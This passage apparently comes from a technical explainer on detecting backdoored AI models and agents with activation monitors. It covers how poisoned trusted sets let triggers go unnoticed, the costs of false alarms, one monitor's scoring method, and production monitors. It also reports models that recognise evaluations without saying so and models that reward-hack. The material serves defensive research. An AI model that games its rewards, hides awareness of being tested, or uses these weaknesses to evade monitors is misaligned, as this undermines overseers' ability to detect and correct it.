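Few papers include a blind test. Kou and colleagues chose their formula after seeing results for the five backdoors, so they then tested it, unchanged, on two agents they had not used to design it. The monitor detected 97.5% of triggered steps in the first and 88.3% in the second, with false positive rates below 1%. The Mahalanobis distance detected 99.8% in the first but only 30.1% in the second.

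### When the trusted set is not clean

If the trusted set contains a triggered input, the monitor can miss the attack. In the toy network, the monitor raised an alarm if a hidden state was more than 0.3 from every trusted one. If the trusted set includes a triggered picture with hidden state (1.6, 0, 1), a new triggered picture at (1.5, 0, 1) is only 0.1 away and raises no alarm.

*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) measured how much poisoned images in the trusted data weaken five defences. With one poisoned image among 100 trusted ones, a detector based on image frequencies caught 3.11% of poisoned images, down from 99.95%. Ten poisoned images among 1,000 cut a model scanner's AUROC from 0.999 to 0.628. None of the five defences monitors activations at run time, and some methods that do, such as SCAn, tolerate more contamination.

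Human checking does not reliably find poisoned images. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, people were good at spotting those with wrong labels but missed some. When the labels were right and the images had been altered only slightly, people did little better than random selection.

*SAGE* (2026) argues that sets of trusted examples of the size these defences assume are likely to be contaminated, but the likelihood depends on where the examples come from. If 1% of a collection is poisoned, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one poisoned example. If the share is 0.00016%, as in the largest model poisoned by Souly and colleagues, even a sample of 1,000 documents has about a 0.2% chance of containing one. The risk is therefore greatest for a defender who takes trusted examples from a small or heavily poisoned data set, or from the supplier of the model.

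A clean trusted set can also become outdated. Suppose a monitor's scores on clean inputs are Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and it raises an alarm above 3. It flags 0.135% of clean inputs, or 1,350 a day in the example. If a new camera raises the average score by 1, the rate rises to 2.3%, or almost 23,000 false alarms a day. The guarantee behind Kou and colleagues' threshold also fails after such a change, because it holds only for clean inputs that resemble those used to set the threshold. Adding recent traffic to the trusted set would bring the rate back down, but unchecked traffic may contain the trigger.

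### Clean inputs that look unusual

False alarms are spread unevenly across clean inputs. A monitor with an average false alarm rate of 1% might never flag an ordinary request but flag half of the clean requests in a rare language, so users of that language would repeatedly trigger false alarms.

Kou and colleagues designed their monitor to separate unusual clean screens from triggered ones. At each step, it works as follows:

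1. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of the hidden state from which the agent chooses its action. If the state is no more unusual than about 95% of clean ones, let the action through.
2. Otherwise, replace the user's instruction with up to four others that name different items on the screen, and measure how far the hidden state moves. A small movement suggests that the instruction no longer controls the action.
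3. Blur up to four regions of the screen in turn and measure the movement again. A large movement suggests that one region controls the action.
4. Compare both movements with those of clean steps whose hidden states are equally unusual.

The anomaly score combines the two comparisons:

score = √(max(u, 0)² + max(v, 0)²)

Here u is the number of standard deviations by which the effect of blurring exceeds its normal value, and v is the number by which the effect of changing the instruction falls below its normal value. In one step with the moving icon, u was 1.35 and v was 3.63, which gives a score of 3.9. In a step with the pattern over the whole screen, v was −1.73 because the agent still followed new instructions, but u was 5.00, so the score was 5.0. Replacing negative values with zero keeps a normal result on one measure from cancelling an abnormal result on the other.

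All of the monitor's false alarms fell on the unusual 5% of clean steps. It flagged about one in seven of those, compared with 91% to 100% of the triggered steps that reached the same stage. Screens from apps the agent had not been trained on were no more likely than others to look unusual. The false positive rate also stayed below 1% under six harmless changes to the input, but these changes did not make more hidden states look unusual, so the test provides little evidence about changes that would.

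### Time, memory and access

At the speeds reported earlier, Beatrix would need 35 seconds of computing to check a million pictures, and AntidoteRT would need about 19 hours. Functional attribution takes 12 seconds per prompt, so checking a million prompts a day would require about 139 data-centre processors running continuously.

Kou and colleagues save time by running the full check only on unusual steps. Their method adds 9% to 10% to the time of an average clean step, which takes about two-thirds of a second. Nearly every triggered step gets the full check and takes about twice as long as usual. TeCo took 12.9 to 15.4 seconds per step on the same agents, which is too slow for most uses of a phone.

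The memory a monitor needs depends on whether it stores hidden states or only a summary of them. In a language model with 32 layers of 4,096 activations, stored in two bytes each, the activations for the last token of a prompt take about 0.26 megabytes, so those for 1,000 trusted prompts fit in 0.26 gigabytes. Storing the activations for every token of a 500-token prompt takes 131 megabytes, or 131 terabytes a day for a million such prompts a day. A covariance matrix for one layer, at four bytes per entry, takes 67 megabytes regardless of how many prompts it was computed from.

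Customers of a hosted model depend on the provider to run the monitor and share its alarms, which gives them little assurance if they suspect the provider. Kou and colleagues suggest that changing the instruction and blurring parts of the screen could also work using only ordinary queries and the agent's answers, but they have not tested this.

### From an alarm to a verdict on the model

An alarm means that an input produced unusual internal values compared with the trusted set. It does not prove that the input contained a trigger, and it is even weaker evidence that the model has a backdoor. In the example, a random input sets off the alarm with a probability of 5% if the model is clean and 5.0009% if it has the backdoor, so one alarm multiplies the odds of a backdoor by only 1.00018.

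Counting alarms hardly helps to detect the backdoor, because the backdoor adds only nine a day, while the daily number of false alarms would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 218. A sudden rise is more likely to come from a new camera or a new group of users.

Alarms become informative when they have something in common. Suppose nine flagged pictures all show the same sticker, and the model labelled them all "speed limit". An investigator can put the sticker on 100 clean pictures of other signs. If the model labels 95 of them "speed limit" too, the investigator has reproduced the behaviour, and the rarity of triggers no longer matters. For screen-using agents, Kou and colleagues' monitor helps find the shared feature by marking the region with the strongest effect. The centre of that region lay inside the trigger in 86% to 99% of correct alarms for three backdoors, but in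 only 49% for a fourth.

The investigator should then repeat the experiment on a separately trained model, because adversarial patches can fool a network that nobody has tampered with, and clean agents sometimes click on pop-ups too. If only the suspect model responds, a backdoor is the likely explanation, although an accidental pattern in its training data could have the same effect. Kou and colleagues ran a similar control by showing triggers to a clean agent. Their monitor flagged about 1% of those steps, close to its normal false positive rate. Beatrix also flags harmless inputs that contain a trigger, so an alarm does not necessarily mean that the backdoor worked.

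Scans that judge a whole model also raise false alarms. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a weight scan that raised no false alarms on models trained with one set of settings, but two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. Alarms from both a scan and a monitor are stronger evidence than an alarm from either alone, unless one unusual but harmless feature of the model caused both.

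### Monitors already in production

Some AI companies already monitor activations, though mostly to catch misbehaviour other than backdoors. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that tools for translating internal activity into text are forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One reason for building them is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which leaves less reasoning in the text to monitor.

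*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to make such translations. One language model describes a hidden state in writing, and a second tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate, so the description has to contain information about the hidden state. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this. Such a description might mention a trigger, but the tests did not measure how often it would.

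Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes linear probes that detect reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. Goodfire, which sells tools for inspecting models, argues that having a second language model judge every output would be slow and far too expensive, while probes can work in real time. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs with three open models on three benchmarks. False alarms matter much less at these rates, because a probe with the same error rates as the monitor in the first example would be right in at least 95% of its alarms.
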